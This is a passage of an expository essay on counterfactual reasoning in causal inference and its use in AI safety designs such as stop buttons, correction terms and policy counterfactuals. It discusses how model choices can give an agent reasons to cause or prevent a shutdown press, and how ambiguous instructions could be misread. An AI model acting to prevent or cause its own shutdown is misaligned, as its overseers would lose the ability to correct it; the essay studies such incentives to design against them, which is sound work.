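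The dispute has continued over medical decisions. Pearl argued in 2000 that counterfactual questions are the norm in practice, because a patient's symptoms usually prompt the decision. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) develops his view that a decision requires only a forecast of the outcome under each available action. Dawid seems right about the common case in which symptoms appear before the decision, because a doctor can compare treated and untreated patients who had them. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls a newer counterfactual approach by Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

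### Narrowing the range

Data can put bounds on the probability of a counterfactual even when they do not determine it. Suppose a trial finds that 60% of headaches go away with aspirin and 40% without it. Of 100 people, 60 would recover with aspirin, and at most 40 of those would have recovered without it, so at least 20 owe their recovery to the aspirin. All 60 could owe their recovery to it if the 40 people who would recover without aspirin are exactly those whose headaches would persist with it. The probability that aspirin made the difference for someone who took it and recovered is therefore between 1/3 and 1.

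The upper end requires that aspirin prolongs some headaches that would have stopped without it. If it never does, an assumption known as monotonicity, the answer is exactly 1/3. Pearl notes that comparing experimental with non-experimental data can refute monotonicity. But it may still be false even if the data do not refute it.

The limits can be narrow if the effect is large. If 95% of people recover with treatment and 5% recover without it, at least 90 of every 95 treated people who recover do so because of the treatment. The probability that the treatment caused a given recovery is therefore between 0.947 and 1. For the lamp, where both rates are 50%, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives limits for systems that change step by step, and for the lamp these are also 0 and 1. *Counterfactual Probabilities*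 applies such limits to product-liability cases and to trials in which patients choose their own treatment.

One could also adopt a general rule about mechanisms. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) notes that counterfactuals about random transitions require further assumptions about the functions. In a Gumbel-max model, each possible outcome gets a random score plus the logarithm of its probability, and the outcome with the highest total occurs. The random scores stay the same when one imagines a different action. The lamp is equally likely to be lit with the switch up or down, so the same outcome has the highest total in both cases, and the lamp would still have been lit. The rule is a sensible default, but it gives the wrong answer if the wiring is two-way.

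The best evidence comes from inspecting the mechanism. An electrician who opens the wall can see which model is correct, and anyone with a key to the upstairs room can try all four combinations of the switches. Dawid can accept this evidence, because these are ordinary observations of a variable that was previously hidden. But if a loose contact also made the lamp flicker at random, the same question would arise about the contact.

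### When the past changes too

A separate objection is that Pearl's counterfactuals often differ from ordinary ones. Suppose a thousand lamps share one power line, which is off. Someone who says "if all the lamps had been lit" normally means that the power would have been on. Applying the do-operator instead sets each lamp to lit separately and leaves the power off. Both readings are coherent.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* makes the ordinary reading precise within Pearl's framework. It keeps every function the same and changes the background variables so that the imagined event occurs. This also requires a probability for each imagined setting of the background variables given the actual setting.

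In the danger-and-button model, suppose that each background variable has a 50% chance of keeping its actual value and is otherwise redrawn. After a press, the imagined days without a press are safe 94% of the time, because the press is usually avoided by removing the danger or the false alarm. The average value of these days is 3.35, compared with −45 under the do-operator. If both variables are always redrawn, the average is 8.66, which is the ordinary conditional expectation. Choosing between these rules is at least as hard to justify from data as choosing functions.

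Backtracking can also change what counts as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and only Suzy's hits it. If Suzy also doesn't throw in the nearest situation where Billy doesn't, the bottle survives in that situation, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its breaking.

This makes backtracking unsuitable for calculating what a press prevented, but useful for explaining a press. An engineer who asks what would have had to be different for nobody to press the button is asking about a different past, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* recommends the method for explaining the decisions of AI systems. A formula with do(B = 0) makes clear which reading the designer chose, but a plain English instruction to "act as you would if nobody had wanted to stop you" is ambiguous, and a language model might interpret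 it to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Which designs depend on single cases

Dawid's objection affects only some of the safety designs, because many of them use nothing beyond interventional expectations or ordinary probabilities.

| Design | What its formula requires | Single-case counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, including causal indifference and the stop button | Expected values with the button or request set each way | No |
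| Two subagents with a veto | The same, given what the agent has observed | No |
| Holtman's planners | Forecasts in an edited model | No |
| Armstrong's detonator and Taylor's die | Probabilities after real chance events | No |
| Correction term averaged over presses | The average value that days with a press would have had without it | Yes, but experiments can measure it |
| Policy counterfactual | What a default policy would have led to in this case | Yes |
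| Path-specific objectives | How the same user would respond to two different sets of posts | Yes |

For the designs marked "No", experiments could in principle check every number. Missing data, hidden common causes and wrong diagrams remain problems, but Dawid's argument about joint distributions does not apply.

A correction term can also give a separate credit for each press, using what happened afterwards as evidence. Suppose a press moves the switch up, and the agent receives a credit of 1 after a press if the lamp would have been lit without it. When the lamp is lit, the credit is 1 in the dummy model and 0 in the two-way model. When it is dark, the credits are reversed. In both models, the credits average 0.5 over all presses. So the choice of model makes individual credits arbitrary but does not give the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press.

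Path-specific objectives have no such protection, because the average itself can depend on the joint distribution of one user's loyalty after calm posts and after polarising ones. A designer would need an assumption that determines quantities no randomised experiment could. Richardson and Robins (2023) object to an assumption of this kind in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*.

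### Armstrong's shared environments

The policy counterfactual rewards the wristband robot according to what would have happened under a default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their definition depends on the particular world model, but say that any model that is equivalent for the agent would also work. They refer readers to Armstrong (2018), *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, for details. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a model in which an agent acts, a hidden state changes probabilistically, and the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state.

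Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if a single agent could never tell them apart. They are *counterfactually* equivalent if even several agents sharing an environment could not tell them apart by comparing their experiences. Agents that share an environment also share its randomness, so if two of them are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action, the same thing happens to both.

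In his example, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to outcome 0 or outcome 1 with equal probability. In one environment, separate coin tosses decide the result of each action. In another, a single toss made in advance gives both actions the same outcome. An agent acting alone can't distinguish these environments, because it takes only one action. With two agents, one could take the first action and get outcome 0 while the other takes the second and gets outcome 1. This combination has a probability of 1/4 with separate tosses and is impossible with a single toss.

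Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every environment is counterfactually equivalent to a deterministic one in which all the uncertainty is about the starting state. His general construction can use far more states than necessary (488,281,250 for the small example, where 8 are enough). He also proves that all counterfactually equivalent deterministic versions allow the same ways of learning about the starting state, so it does not matter which one a designer uses.

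These results fix a weakness in the policy counterfactual, whose formula resamples later chance events, including the young-looking adult's face. In a deterministic version, the starting state includes the outcome of every chance event, so the formula holds all those outcomes fixed, as Pearl's method does.

However, the results do not remove the arbitrariness that Dawid identified. A POMDP specifies the probability of each next state after each action, but not how the luck of one action relates to the luck of another. Armstrong's formula for shared luck stipulates that the chance events are independent by multiplying their probabilities. A designer who thinks that a single toss decides the outcomes of both actions has to build this into the hidden state, and nothing a single agent observes can show which assumption is right.

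Programmers can observe both outcomes in a simulation by running it twice with the same random numbers and different actions, but the comparison depends on how they wrote the program. One version might draw a single random number for both actions and another a separate number for each, which would leave the probabilities identical but change the counterfactuals.

If the switch is up and the lamp is lit, the probability that the lamp would have been lit with the switch down is 1 in the dummy model, 0 in the two-way model and 1/2 with independent luck. Suppose a robot has moved the switch up and sees that the lamp is lit. It earns 1 for going upstairs if the lamp would have been lit with the switch down, and loses 1 for going if it would not. The robot chooses to go under the dummy model, chooses to stay under the two-way model, and is indifferent if the luck is independent.

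Armstrong and O'Rourke are right that all three versions work in the sense that the event is unriggable, because the robot can't raise the average probability that the lamp would have been lit. But the versions lead to different behavior, even though the robot can never distinguish them by observation.

### Models that only specify

Holtman's general reply to doubts about Pearl's framework is that his own models are specifications, not theories. He illustrates the difference with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. If someone throws two ones and records a score of 12, a model meant as a theory of the game is false, but one meant as a specification remains valid and the player has made a mistake.

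The reply works for the deletions in Holtman's planning models. When he leaves the operating mode out of a planning diagram, he is not claiming that the real agent lacks one. The robot's designer could similarly decide that its reward will be calculated with the dummy model, whatever the real wiring is. The reward is then well defined, and nobody has to hold an unjustified belief about the lamp.

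But the designer presumably had a purpose, such as making the robot go upstairs only when the lamp would have been lit without its interference. The model that treats the downstairs switch as a dummy serves that purpose only if the switch really is one. Although a specification can't be false, it can produce the wrong behavior, and predicting whether it will requires a theory of the world.

Holtman's own planners need such a theory too, because they choose real actions using learned predictions. He distinguishes the risk that an agent mispredicts the results of its actions from the risk that its goal is badly specified, and concentrates on the goal. That focus is reasonable, but his edits make prediction harder, because the agent's records contain no cases in which it kept working after a press.

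A few test runs could fill that gap. More evenings with the lamp would not help in the case of the robot on the stairs. Somebody would have to inspect the wiring instead.
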